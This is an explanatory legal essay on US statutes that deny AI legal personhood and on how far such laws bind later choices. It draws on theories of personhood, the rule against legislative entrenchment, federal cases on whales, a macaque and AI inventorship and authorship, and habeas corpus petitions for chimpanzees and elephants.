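# Laws that deny AI legal personhood in advance, and how far they bind later choices

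## Legal persons, standing and the ways a law can bind later choices

A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties of its own. Human beings are legal persons from birth, and companies and states are legal persons too. In July 2022, Idaho enacted the first US law denying that status to artificial intelligence, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025). North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have since passed similar laws, and other states have considered them.

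An exclusion law is a statute under which named nonhuman entities are not, or may not become, legal persons or parties to a lawsuit. An inclusion law gives a nonhuman entity rights of its own, as New Zealand's parliament did for the Whanganui River in 2017. Idaho's legislators passed their exclusion law before any court had granted personhood to an AI system, so they were deciding mostly for judges, city councils and legislators who would face the question later, about different AI systems. An early law's lock-in is the degree to which it makes a later, different choice impossible, difficult or unlikely.

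### Personhood comes in parts

The traditional definition of a legal person is easy to meet. The American jurist Bryant Smith wrote in 1928 that "to confer legal rights or to impose legal duties" is to confer legal personality, so a single right is enough. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an organisation that seeks legal rights for animals, quotes this line in the *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that opened its lawsuit. The legal theorist Visa Kurki, in *Legal Personhood* (2023), calls this family of definitions the Orthodox View, and until recently nearly all jurists held some version of it. Some versions require rights or duties, some require both (which awkwardly excludes infants), and some require only the capacity to hold rights.

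Kurki objects that the Orthodox View fits borderline cases poorly. Slaves in the antebellum United States were property for most purposes, yet the state could prosecute them and they could appeal their convictions. If having one right makes someone a legal person, they were legal persons, but people don't normally describe slavery that way.

Kurki's alternative is the Bundle Theory, in which personhood is a large set of separable "incidents". An infant has the passive incidents. The law protects her life, liberty and body, she can own property, nobody can own her, and a representative can sue in her name. An adult also has the active incidents, such as making contracts without a representative and answering for crimes. Because an entity can hold some incidents without others, the boundary between persons and nonpersons is blurred, and Kurki concedes that the Orthodox View draws a cleaner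 one.

Corporations have only some of the rights and duties that a legal person can have. They can make contracts, buy land, sue and be sued, but, as Schane points out in *The Corporation Is a Person*, they cannot vote, hold public office or be jailed. The arrangement exists because it is useful to people. Kalantry notes that it lets investors pool their money and limit their losses, and gives anyone a company harms somebody to sue.

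Ships are an older example. In *Tucker v. Alexandroff* (1902), the US Supreme Court said that a ship acquires "a personality of her own" when she is launched, and can then make contracts and be liable for her own obligations. A creditor can sue the ship in port even when her owner is out of reach.

A pet trust comes closer to a single incident. Some US states let an owner leave money in trust with an animal as the beneficiary, and Utah's statute forbids the trustee to spend it on anything but the trust's purposes or the animal's benefit. One can argue, as Kurki does, that such an animal already owns property, though it also remains property. (The Nonhuman Rights Project has built part of its case against Utah's exclusion law on pet trusts.)

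The effect of a ban on AI personhood depends on how personhood is defined. If having one right makes something a legal person, the ban rules out giving an AI system any rights at all. If personhood means having most of the bundle, a legislature could, for example, let an AI system hold property and still deny that it had made the system a person.

A statute that gives something "rights" does not necessarily make it a legal person. Virginia's code gives delivery robots on the pavement "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Kurki reads this as drafting shorthand for applying the pedestrian rules to the robots, and notes that the same code refers to the rights of bicycles. A driver who crushed a delivery robot would presumably owe compensation to its owner, not to the robot.

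Something can be a legal person without having a mind. The jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881 that the judges who treated ships as persons knew that a ship "is no more alive than a mill-wheel". The philosopher John Dewey wrote in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926) that the word "person" "signifies what law makes it signify". In *Legal Personhood and the Firm*, the economist David Gindis blames much of the confusion over companies on people who equate a legal person with a human or rational being.

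An entity is conscious if it has experiences, and it has moral status if it matters for its own sake. Legal personhood is separate from both. A pig can suffer but is legally property, while a shell company can sue although it feels nothing. Moral status and convenience may each be a reason to grant personhood, but neither confers it automatically. A statute denying personhood to AI therefore doesn't settle whether an AI system could be conscious, and proof that one was conscious would not repeal the statute.

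There may be a limit on what a legislature can make a legal person. Kurki doubts that a particular sip of coffee could be made one, because nothing can be good or bad for a sip. But that limit is contested, and it concerns what an entity must be like, not what lawmakers have chosen so far.

### Rights held by an entity and duties concerning it

Lawyers use "right" loosely, and the jurist Wesley Hohfeld (1919), in *Hohfeld on Rights*, thought the habit of reducing every legal relation to "rights" and "duties" was one of the greatest obstacles to clear legal thinking. Suppose Jane has a right to look at her neighbour's garden from her window. This right is only a liberty, because she does nothing wrong by looking but the neighbour may block her view with a tall fence. A claim-right is stronger because someone else has a corresponding duty.

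A legal duty concerning a thing does not always give that thing a claim-right. A museum guard must not damage the paintings, but the paintings have no rights. A man who starves his dog also breaks a legal duty, but whether that duty gives the dog a right depends on the theory of rights. Under the will theory, a right-holder is someone who can enforce or waive another person's duty, as a lender can forgive a debt. A dog can do neither, so it has no right. Under the interest theory, the dog already has a right because the duty serves its interests. Kurki takes this second view, but borrows the legal scholar Saskia Stucki's distinction that cruelty laws give animals at most "simple" rights, which fall well short of the strong, enforceable protections that people have.

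In practice, under both theories, the dog cannot bring a claim and a prosecutor decides whether to act. A state can therefore deny that animals are legal persons and still keep all its cruelty laws.

### Who may sue, and whose rule prevails

Standing is the right to bring a particular claim before a court. It overlaps with legal personhood but differs from it. A company is a legal person, but it cannot sue over a stranger's broken contract. People who have standing can also sue to protect a place that has no rights of its own.

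In 2006, the Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged a Utah state permit for a coal-fired power plant in an area that includes a national park. Utah's courts recognise a traditional route to standing and an alternative one, open to an appropriate party raising an issue of significant public importance. The Utah Supreme Court granted the club standing by the alternative route, so the landscape did not need to be a party. Federal courts are stricter and require an injury to the individual plaintiff.

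Judges also make common law, the rules that courts develop case by case and can extend or cut back without waiting for a legislature. Utah's Supreme Court, for example, abolished the action for "criminal conversation", which let a wronged spouse sue the other spouse's lover, because it considered the action unfair and bad policy. A court that can abolish a legal claim on its own authority might also recognise a new right-holder. An exclusion law is partly a way to prevent that, since a legislature can usually override common law by statute.

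A state's constitution ranks above its statutes, which rank above local ordinances and common law. When a state law overrides or forbids local law on a subject, lawyers call it state preemption.

*State Con Law Case of the Week* (Sanders 2021) describes a dispute that tested several of these levels at once. In 2000 South Carolina's legislature removed the Confederate flag from the state capitol. In exchange, it barred the state and all local governments from removing various monuments or renaming streets and parks, and it required a two-thirds vote in each house to change the law. In *Pinckney v. Peeler* (2021) the state's Supreme Court struck down the two-thirds clause, because only a constitution can stop the legislature from acting by majority vote. The court upheld the limits on local governments, so the law still bound every town in the state, though the legislature could now change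 it by majority vote.

### Why one legislature cannot bind the next

The first half of that result follows an old rule that one legislature cannot bind the next. Ohio passed a statute that "permanently established" the town of Canfield as the seat of Mahoning County, and a later legislature moved the seat anyway. In *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879), the US Supreme Court allowed the move, holding that successive legislatures stand on "a footing of perfect equality". *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (Point of Order, 2013) quotes the Court's earlier statement, from 1853, that "no one legislature can, by its own act, disarm their successors".

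If two statutes from the same legislature flatly conflict, the later one governs. A clause forbidding repeal does not protect the earlier statute because, as Cicero pointed out, repealing the statute also repeals the clause.

In Britain the rule follows from the supremacy of Parliament. American legislatures are not supreme, and Levinson and Sachs (2015) observe in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* that the rule's exact source in US constitutional law has never been entirely clear. The most persuasive justification is that the people bind their legislators through a constitution, and a legislature that could pass unrepealable statutes would be amending the constitution by ordinary vote. Utah's Chief Justice Roger McDonough warned in a 1948 opinion that, without the rule, each legislature could remove another subject from its successors' control until little remained for them to decide.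 A more practical argument is that later legislators know more.

Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue that courts and scholars should drop the rule. They point out that Cicero's trick fails against a clause that protects itself as well as the policy, such as one requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal either the ban or the two-thirds requirement. They also think binding future legislatures can be useful, because a lender may charge a government less interest if a bare majority cannot later repudiate the debt. These are good arguments against the claim that entrenchment is impossible or pointless, but they have not changed the law. Levinson and Sachs still described the rule as the consensus view in 2015, and South Carolina's court applied it in 2021.

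Government contracts are a partial exception to the rule that a legislature cannot bind later ones, because courts sometimes hold a state to a contract that an earlier legislature made. A law that denies AI legal personhood is an ordinary statute, not a contract, so a later legislature can repeal it by an ordinary vote.

### Five kinds of lock-in

A law that is easy to repeal on paper can still constrain later choices. This lock-in can take at least five forms, and a law may have a lot of one and none of another.

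| Kind | Question to ask | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Can the same body repeal the law by ordinary vote? | South Carolina's two-thirds clause would have prevented this, had it survived. |
| Judicial | Does the law bar courts from acting? | Utah's 2024 law forbids courts to recognise AI as a legal person. |
| Local | Does the law bar cities and agencies from acting? | South Carolina's towns could not rename streets that the state had protected. |
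| Political | What does repeal cost? | Congress may repeal Social Security, the US public pension, but its recipients would fight back. |
| Signalling | Do officials and researchers treat the question as closed? | In 1953 the philosopher H. L. A. Hart reported that many thought the debate over corporate personality dead. |

Levinson and Sachs study political lock-in most closely. Before Social Security, older Americans were not a powerful constituency. The programme gave them benefits to defend and the resources to organise. Franklin Roosevelt intended this, saying that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. Physical changes can work the same way. A council that wants to keep bicycles out of a park could replace the concrete paths with gravel. Its successors could still readmit cyclists, but they would first have to pay to repave the paths.

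Signalling is harder to identify. Levinson and Sachs would not count it, because they take people's preferences as given and look only for obstacles that stop a present majority from getting what it wants. But a law that persuades officials to stop asking a question may keep such a majority from ever forming, so signalling belongs on the list, though evidence for it will usually be thin. Hart's example also shows that closed questions can reopen without the repeal of a statute, since scholars are again arguing about corporate personality.

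A law's survival is poor evidence of any kind of lock-in. Levinson and Sachs point out that laws against murder have lasted for centuries because people still want them, so their age doesn't show that they are entrenched. Testing for lock-in requires comparing what followed a law with what would probably have happened without it. Kalantry reported in 2025 that no court had yet granted personhood to an AI system. If no judge in a given state would have done so for another twenty years, a ban on judges doing so would change no rulings in that time, whereas the same ban would change a great deal if a judge was about to grant it.

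Nobody can observe what would have happened without the law, so the comparison relies instead on what courts were already deciding before it passed, what happened in similar places that never passed such a law, and what people did next when the law blocked what they first tried.

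## When federal statutes say nothing: the whales, the macaque and the AI author

Most federal statutes that create rights, such as the right to challenge a government project or to own a copyright, don't mention animals or machines. Federal courts have had to decide whether those rights extend to whales, a monkey and AI systems. Their rulings are good evidence of what happens without an exclusion law, at least for claims based on a federal statute.

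### The whales and the Navy's sonar

The leading case is *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the western states. A self-appointed lawyer sued President George W. Bush and the defence secretary in the name of all the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises. The Navy had developed a sonar that finds quiet submarines by sending loud, low-frequency pulses hundreds of miles through the water. The lawyer argued that the pulses damaged the animals' tissues and disrupted their feeding and mating. He asked the court to bar the Navy from using the sonar in wartime or under heightened threat until the government had completed the reviews that three environmental statutes required.

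The Ninth Circuit had seemed to settle the question in 1988, when it wrote that the palila, an endangered Hawaiian bird, "wings its way into federal court as a plaintiff in its own right". In 1995 two federal trial courts relied on this sentence to hold that a seabird and a sea turtle could sue under the Endangered Species Act. Other trial courts had dismissed the sentence as a passing remark, and in 2004 the Ninth Circuit agreed, calling its own words "little more than rhetorical flourishes". The judges in 1988 had not needed to decide whether the palila had standing, because the Sierra Club and other human plaintiffs had sued alongside it and nobody doubted their standing.

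The court still had to answer two questions about the whales. The first was whether they met the requirements of Article III of the US Constitution, which limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". A plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy, and Congress cannot waive this requirement. If the whales met it, the second question was whether Congress had given them a right to sue under the particular statute.

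The court agreed with the whales' lawyer on the constitutional question. Nothing in Article III explicitly limits lawsuits to humans, and federal courts already hear cases in the names of companies, ships, infants and people too ill to speak for themselves. The court saw no reason why Congress could not allow suits in the names of animals too.

But the court found that Congress had not given whales the right to sue under the Endangered Species Act. The Act lets "any person" sue to enforce it, and defines "person" to include individuals, companies, government bodies and "any other entity subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". The court concluded from the Act's structure that this last phrase does not cover whales. Congress had defined "fish or wildlife" separately and authorised persons to sue on wildlife's behalf, so animals were, in the court's words, "the protected rather than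 the protectors".

The other two environmental statutes have no provision that let the whales sue directly. One forbids people to harass or kill marine mammals without permission, and the other requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. People enforcing them usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a "person" harmed by a federal agency go to court. Congress defined that word to cover individuals, partnerships, corporations, associations and other organisations. Judges read broadly which harms count under this Act, but the Ninth Circuit held that they should not read "person" as broadly.

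The whales' lawyer also argued that they were an "association". The court replied that an association can normally sue for its members only if the members could sue for themselves, and that Congress had not meant the word to cover a group of animals.

The court summed up its approach by quoting a 1993 ruling against a dolphin, which said that if Congress and the president had meant to let animals sue, "they could, and should, have said so plainly". Under such a rule, judges assume in advance that a statute does not let animals sue unless it says so, and anyone who wants a different result has to persuade Congress to write it into law.

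People could still go to court over the sonar, even though the whales could not. In 2003 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had won an injunction restricting the sonar's routine peacetime use in areas rich in marine life. The Ninth Circuit had also held that people with a conservation, recreational or economic interest in marine mammals could sue to make someone apply for a permit.

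### A monkey's copyright

In 2011 a crested macaque called Naruto allegedly took several photographs of himself in an Indonesian reserve, using a camera that the photographer David Slater had left unattended. Slater published them in a book. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) sued him for copyright infringement on Naruto's behalf and asked the court to let it administer the monkey's copyright.

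PETA lost in the Ninth Circuit's *Naruto v. Slater* (2018). The judges reduced the 2004 ruling to the rule that animals can sue under an Act of Congress only if the Act plainly states that they can. They added that the earlier court had not relied on the words "person" and "individual". That reading is debatable, because the 2004 opinion discussed the definition of "person" at length, but it makes the rule broader, since a judge can now apply it without finding any word in the statute that excludes animals.

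PETA objected that companies can sue under the Copyright Act even though it doesn't expressly authorise them to. The court answered that people form and own companies, and that the Supreme Court already treats companies as persons. So a statute that mentions neither companies nor animals will usually cover companies but not animals. The judges also found signs that the Act excludes animals, since it lets an author's widow, widower and children inherit certain rights.

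All three judges thought the 2004 court was wrong to say that animals could satisfy Article III. But a three-judge panel cannot overrule an earlier one, so the two-judge majority held that Naruto had constitutional standing, even though it wrote in a footnote that animals have none. It urged the full court to reconsider. The Animal Legal Defense Fund's *En Banc Review Requested in “Monkey Selfie” Copyright Case* (2018) reported that the court itself had called for a vote on rehearing the case, but the decision survived, and another appeals court cited it in 2025.

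PETA had sued as Naruto's "next friend", someone who brings a claim for a person unable to do so, such as a child. The whole panel agreed that animals cannot have next friends unless Congress authorises it. The third judge, N. Randy Smith, thought the case should have ended there, because nobody can find out whether a monkey wants a copyright, so an advocacy group can pursue its own aims in the monkey's name.

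PETA's conduct gave this worry some support. After the oral argument, it settled with Slater, who agreed to give a quarter of his earnings from the book to charities protecting the macaques' habitat. Naruto was not a party to the settlement. PETA and Slater's side then asked the court to dismiss the appeal and erase the lower court's ruling against Naruto. The majority refused and wrote that PETA seemed to be using Naruto "as an unwitting pawn in its ideological goals".

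Smith also had "grave doubts" that a statute expressly letting next friends sue for animals would survive Article III, since such suits have no history from before the Constitution. If he is right, Congress could not let animals into federal court this way, even with a clearly worded statute. His view isn't the law in the Ninth Circuit, where the 2004 ruling still binds. The problem also would not arise in state courts, because Article III does not apply to them.

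### An AI inventor and an AI author

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler raised similar questions about machines in court. In 2019 he filed two patent applications naming an AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor. He submitted the inventor's sworn statement on its behalf, along with a document assigning its rights to himself. The patent office told him to name a human inventor, and he sued.

The Patent Act gives some guidance, because since 2011 it has defined an inventor as the "individual" or individuals who invented something. It does not define "individual", but the Supreme Court held in 2012 that in federal statutes the word means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, found no such indication. The Act requires an inventor to swear to being the original inventor, and it refers to that inventor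 as "himself or herself", not "itself". The court said it did not need to consider the nature of invention or whether AI systems had rights.

Thaler pointed out that other parts of the Act use the broader word "whoever", which covers companies. The Federal Circuit replied that being able to infringe a patent doesn't make a company capable of being an inventor. The court had already ruled that neither corporations nor governments can be inventors, although both are legal persons. Making an AI system a legal person would therefore not make it an inventor unless Congress also changed the Patent Act.

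The copyright case was closer to true silence, because the Copyright Act doesn't define "author". Thaler applied to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", listing an AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author and himself as its owner. The Copyright Office refused to register it, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

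The court inferred the meaning of "author" from the rest of the Act. Copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists, so the author would normally need to be able to own property. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Spouses and children can inherit some of an author's rights, transfers require a signature, and joint authors must intend to combine their work. Where the Act refers to machines, it treats them as tools that belong to someone.

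None of these features is essential. The D.C. Circuit noted that married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrighted books even when the law barred them from owning the copyrights. The court argued that the provisions, taken together, make sense only if authors are human.

The court found further support in the history of the Act. The Copyright Office had formally required human authorship since 1973, and Congress kept the word "author" when it passed the current Act in 1976. A commission that Congress had created in 1974 to study the new technology likened a computer to a camera or a typewriter. (The commission's final report came out two years after the Act, so it is only indirect evidence of what Congress had in mind.)

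Thaler's best argument from the text was that companies can already be authors. If an employee writes a manual at work, the Act provides that the employer is "considered the author". The D.C. Circuit relied heavily on the word "considered", which it took to mean that a human creates the work and the law then passes the author's rights to the employer. On that reading, if Congress had wanted companies to be authors in the ordinary sense, it would have written that they "are" the authors.

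The ruling did not decide whether the Constitution itself requires human authors. It also did not decide whether Thaler could have claimed authorship because he built and used the machine, since he had failed to make that argument to the Copyright Office. A person who uses AI can still register a work if they contributed enough to it. *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary on the ruling, expects the human-author rule to have little practical effect because applicants can name the person who used the AI. The rule may have more effect than that, since the Copyright Office has refused to register AI-generated images in a comic book even though the applicant named a human author.

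The judges knew that machines might change. They mentioned Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and wrote that there would be "time enough for Congress and the Copyright Office" to deal with such machines when they existed.

On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, had argued that the case raised only the narrow question of whether a machine can be an author. People on both sides of the debate had asked the justices to clarify the law, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026). The appeals court's ruling stands, but declining a case sets no precedent, so the Court could still take up the question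 in a later one.

### Colombia's hippos in an Ohio court

Thaler pointed out to the Federal Circuit that South Africa had granted patents naming DABUS as the inventor. The court replied that South Africa's patent office had not been interpreting the American Patent Act. A 2021 order from a federal court in Ohio seems at first to support the opposite result.

The drug trafficker Pablo Escobar kept four hippos at his estate in Colombia. After his death they escaped and bred, and by 2021 there were roughly 100. A Colombian lawyer sued in the hippos' name to stop the government from killing them and have it give them a contraceptive instead. Colombian law lets animals bring such cases. The lawyer wanted testimony from two wildlife experts in Ohio. A US statute, Section 1782, lets an "interested person" in a foreign lawsuit ask a federal court for help in getting testimony.

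A magistrate judge granted the request. The Animal Legal Defense Fund, which had helped to file it, called the decision a "critical milestone" in *Animals Recognized as Legal Persons for the First Time in U.S. Court* (2021). It reasoned that a party to a foreign case is an interested person and that the hippos were parties, so the court must have recognised them as persons under Section 1782.

The order had much less substance than the announcement. *Colombia's 'Cocaine Hippos' Are Not Persons Under US Law* (Goldberg, 2021) reports that it was three lines long and that the judge issued it on the day of the application, without a hearing or an opposing party. *Hippos Are Legally People?* (Simpson and Pardo, 2021) adds that she signed wording the applicants' lawyers had drafted. Goldberg is a defence lawyer who openly criticises animal rights litigation, but *Hippos Recognized As Legal Persons?*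 (Bowling, 2021), written for a university law centre, also concludes that the court made no finding about the hippos' status.

The application argued only that the hippos qualified under Section 1782 because Colombia accepted them as litigants, even if they would not be "recognized as persons in our domestic legal system". Without the Colombian case they would have had little chance, because Section 1782 doesn't define "person" and Congress's general definition for federal statutes doesn't mention animals. As Simpson and Pardo point out, the Animal Legal Defense Fund had itself failed in 2019 to persuade an appeals court that a Bengal tiger was an "individual" under the Freedom of Information Act.

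The judge may still have been right to grant the request. Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2021), by a lawyer who considers the campaign for animal personhood absurd, compares the hippos to a foreign trust. An American trust generally sues through its trustee, but another country might let the trust itself sue. It would make little sense for an American court to refuse help because the two countries disagree about who can sue.

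Colombia's rule helped the hippos because Section 1782 depends on who is taking part in a case abroad, but South Africa's patents did nothing for DABUS because the Patent Act has its own test of who counts as an inventor in the United States. The hippos gained at most the right to question two witnesses.

### Whether exclusion laws are redundant

For rights under federal statutes, an exclusion law is mostly redundant, because courts already leave animals and AI systems out of statutes that don't mention them. Naruto lost in 2018, and a 2017 law declaring that animals cannot own copyrights would not have changed the result. Utah has defended its ban on AI personhood partly by arguing that it only codifies existing law.

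An exclusion law also adds little to what a later legislature has to do. To let whales sue under the Endangered Species Act, Congress would need a majority in each house to pass a sentence adding them to the list of those who may sue, whether or not an earlier statute had expressly excluded them.

Judges, however, made the default rule and can change it. Two courts let animals sue because of one colourful sentence in the palila case, and the Ninth Circuit took 16 years to correct the impression it had given. An express exclusion in the Endangered Species Act would have prevented that. A judge could similarly decide that a more capable AI system fitted the word "author". The D.C. Circuit left little room for this because it wanted Congress to make any such change, but its reasons depended partly on what machines are like, including its statement that they "lack minds". An exclusion law that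 names AI would apply regardless of what later systems could do.

The objection is weakest for common law. The rule that Congress must speak plainly governs how judges read statutes, but a common-law claim might not depend on a statute, and these federal rulings don't bind state judges when they extend their own common law. The effect of a state exclusion law therefore depends on how willing those judges are to recognise a nonhuman as a person. Animal advocates have tested this mainly by filing habeas corpus petitions for captive chimpanzees and elephants.

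## Elephants, chimpanzees and goldfish: animal claims to rights in court

Habeas corpus is a court procedure in which a judge orders a jailer to show that a prisoner's confinement is lawful, and frees the prisoner if the jailer cannot. The Nonhuman Rights Project has used it since 2013 for captive chimpanzees and elephants, because it avoids most of the obstacles that stopped the lawsuits for the whales and the macaque.

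Habeas corpus comes from English common law, so no legislature has to create a right for animals first. The group files in state courts, where Article III does not apply. A stranger can usually apply on behalf of a prisoner who is unable to, so Congress does not need to authorise a next friend. Judges have also extended habeas corpus before. In 1772 an English court used it to free James Somerset, an enslaved man whose owner was about to ship him to Jamaica. Davis, one of the group's lawyers, argues in *Our Case for Elephant Rights in Hawai‘i Continues* that the common law should now adapt to what scientists have learned about animals.

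The retired New York judge Fahey (2026) recalls in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* that the group's early petitions claimed the animals' captivity was itself unlawful, however comfortable it might be. They did not allege any breach of the cruelty laws or ask for the animals' welfare to be improved.

### The argument and the evidence for it

The group's case has six steps:

1. Habeas corpus protects a common-law right to bodily liberty, and judges should update the common law as knowledge and values change.
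2. A legal person need not be human, since companies are legal persons.
3. The right to bodily liberty exists to protect autonomy, the ability to choose how to live.
4. Chimpanzees and elephants are autonomous.
5. A being can hold a right without being able to bear duties, as infants do.
6. Chimpanzees and elephants therefore hold at least this one right, and whoever confines them should have to justify it to a judge.

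Judges have mostly accepted that the animals are autonomous. New York's highest court called it "essentially undisputed" that elephants have self-awareness, long-term memory and empathy. In Michigan, the group's experts included the primatologist Jane Goodall. In its filings there, the group described Bruno, a chimpanzee in a biomedical facility who had learned some sign language and who signed "key out" when a researcher asked for his name.

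The disagreement is about whether autonomy is what gives someone the right, and whether a court is the right body to decide that.

### Tommy, Kiko and the argument from duties

The first petitions concerned two chimpanzees in New York State. Tommy lived in a small cage on a used-trailer lot, and Kiko in a cage in a cement storefront. The trial courts rejected both petitions because a chimpanzee is not a "person".

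In 2014 an appeals court in Albany upheld the decision against Tommy, a chimpanzee, reasoning that chimpanzees "cannot bear any legal duties" and that nobody can hold them legally accountable. Infants and people in a coma can't bear legal duties either. A second New York appeals court replied in 2017 that these people are still members of the human community. That reply protects infants, but it abandons the first court's reason, because it bases an infant's right on being human and makes her capacity for duties irrelevant.

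New York's highest court later tried to combine the two reasons, writing that animals can bear duties "neither individually nor collectively". On this view the capacity belongs to the species, and an infant benefits from it as a member. The court did not explain why one individual's liberty should depend on what other members of its species can do. In Kurki's Bundle Theory, the group bringing the case was asking for only one of the passive incidents infants already hold.

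The highest court refused to hear the chimpanzees' cases in 2015 and 2018. Fahey, then a judge on the court, agreed with the 2018 refusal but wrote a separate opinion questioning the lower courts' reasoning. He thought that whether a being may use habeas corpus should depend on its nature, particularly its capacity for self-determination, and not on its species or its ability to bear duties.

### Happy the elephant

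The court agreed to hear the next case, which concerned Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years. The zoo's only other elephant, Patty, was hostile to her, so keepers housed the two in adjoining enclosures. The Nonhuman Rights Project conceded that the zoo complied with every regulation on elephant care, but asked a court to send Happy to a sanctuary. The group's experts described elephants in general and did not comment on Happy's circumstances. The zoo's chief veterinarian testified that a move would cause her substantial stress and put her health at serious risk.

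On June 14, 2022, the court ruled against Happy by five votes to two. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote the majority opinion, which four other judges joined (Dhanis and Nerozzi, 2022). She wrote in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (DiFiore, 2022) that habeas corpus protects the liberty of humans "because they are humans", so an animal's intelligence or autonomy makes no difference. She rejected the comparison with companies because people act through companies, and companies bear duties in exchange for their rights. A company also cannot use habeas corpus, since nobody can hold it in custody.

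DiFiore also argued that by asking for Happy to be moved to a larger enclosure rather than set free, the group implicitly admitted that Happy had no right to liberty. New York courts generally grant habeas corpus only to someone entitled to immediate release. Child custody cases weaken this argument, because courts have used habeas corpus to move a child from one adult's custody to another's, and nobody infers from this that children have no right to liberty.

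The majority worried most about where such rulings would stop. The group said it wanted one right for one elephant. DiFiore answered that a ruling for Happy would have an "enormous destabilizing impact on modern society", because lawyers could make the same argument for farm animals, laboratory animals and pets. In her view, courts would have no standard for deciding which species qualified, who could sue for them or when a confinement was unjust.

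Judge Rowan Wilson's dissent opens with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man whom the same zoo exhibited in its monkey house in 1906. Wilson compared him to Happy because both suffered from a confinement that broke no statute and did society little or no good. He did not equate the two, and wrote that humans should have greater rights than elephants.

Wilson thought it irrelevant whether Happy was a "person". New York's habeas statute uses the word, but it only sets out procedure, and its drafters left judges to decide who qualifies. He noted that courts had used habeas corpus for enslaved people while the law still treated them as property. The majority called this an "odious comparison". It is uncomfortable, but Wilson was making the narrower legal point that being someone's property had not prevented a court from hearing the claim.

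He also denied that a being must have duties to have rights. He argued that people can confer rights on elephants, and already do, even though elephants cannot confer rights on people. Some objected that no court had ever granted such a petition, and he replied that the same objection would have defeated every new use of habeas corpus. He cited an 1881 ruling in which the same court dropped the old common law rule that taking someone's dog was not larceny. The court did so because the rule no longer suited modern society.

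Wilson would have sent the case back, without freeing Happy, for a hearing at which a judge weighed the value of her confinement to the zoo and to society against the harm to her. DiFiore objected that habeas corpus is for deciding whether a detention is legal, not where the detainee would be better off, and that Wilson's test established only that "elephants qualify, ants do not." The test would have given trial judges a lot of discretion, although they exercise similar discretion when they decide where a child should live.

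Judge Jenny Rivera based the right more directly on autonomy in a separate dissent. She tried to limit the consequences by distinguishing elephants from domestic animals, which live comfortably among people. The majority found this distinction arbitrary and objected that she had not defined autonomy, which might cover a vast number of species.

The five-to-two vote would probably have been four to three if Fahey had still been on the court. He had voted to hear the case but reached the compulsory retirement age before the argument, and his 2026 brief endorses both dissents. Wilson became the court's chief judge in 2023. Publicity about Happy's case also helped motivate Utah's exclusion law.

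### Colorado and Michigan

In Colorado, the group petitioned on behalf of five African elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. ABC News' *Can an elephant sue to leave a zoo?* reports that Justice Melissa Hart asked at the argument, "How do I know when it stops?" and wondered whether people's pets would be next. The Colorado Supreme Court (2025) ruled against the elephants on January 21, 2025, with all six participating justices joining Justice Maria Berkenkotter's opinion.

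Berkenkotter wrote that the case "boils down to whether an elephant is a person", as the ABA Journal reported, and that the answer did not depend on the justices' regard for elephants. The group had chosen habeas corpus to avoid depending on the wording of a statute, but the court ruled against it based on the wording of Colorado's habeas statute. Nonprofit Issues' *Animals Lose Again, Denied Standing to Sue for Rights* quotes the court's conclusion that including animals would be a "monumental change" that legislators would have made explicit. Federal judges had used much the same reasoning against the whales.

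*Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* concerned seven chimpanzees at a private roadside zoo in Michigan. The state's constitution protects habeas corpus, and Ackerman (2025), writing for a unanimous panel of the Michigan Court of Appeals, accepted that no statute could narrow that protection. The panel therefore had to decide what "person" meant at common law, and it turned to William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist whose *Commentaries* American courts still consult.

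Blackstone treated humans as persons and animals as property, citing the passage in Genesis that gives mankind dominion over animals. Ackerman concluded that the common law still does the same. An exception for intelligent animals would have "no natural stopping point", he wrote, quoting Holmes's remark that even a dog can tell being kicked from being stumbled over. He took the opposite view from Wilson on slavery, arguing that the atrocity was the law's treatment of persons as property. In his view, the cases that freed enslaved people recognised existing persons rather than extending personhood to anything new.

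The panel declined to change the rule, saying that only the state's Supreme Court could make so large a change to the common law. It also reasoned that people give up some of their natural liberty in return for society's protection, an exchange that animals cannot make.

On July 17, 2026, the Michigan Supreme Court issued a one-sentence order declining to hear the appeal in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026). Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented. She questioned whether Blackstone's eighteenth-century interpretation of Genesis was a sound basis for Michigan law, and noted that the word "despotic", which he attached to human dominion, does not appear in Genesis 1. The two nineteenth-century Michigan cases the panel relied on established that people can own animals, but neither involved habeas corpus. She added that if personhood required consent to society's rules,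 many children and infirm adults would not be persons.

Welch wanted the court to hear the case and consider whether the science should change the law, but she did not say that the chimpanzees should win. The Nonhuman Rights Project filed its *Motion for Reconsideration* (2026) on August 6. Unless the justices change their minds, the lower court's published opinion remains the law in Michigan.

### Mari and Vaigai in Hawaii

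The Nonhuman Rights Project petitioned in 2023 on behalf of Mari and Vaigai, Asian elephants aged 51 and 41 who share a 1.5-acre enclosure at the Honolulu Zoo. A trial court dismissed the case in 2024. Hawaii's Supreme Court is the third state high court to consider such a petition, according to the Nonhuman Rights Project (2026).

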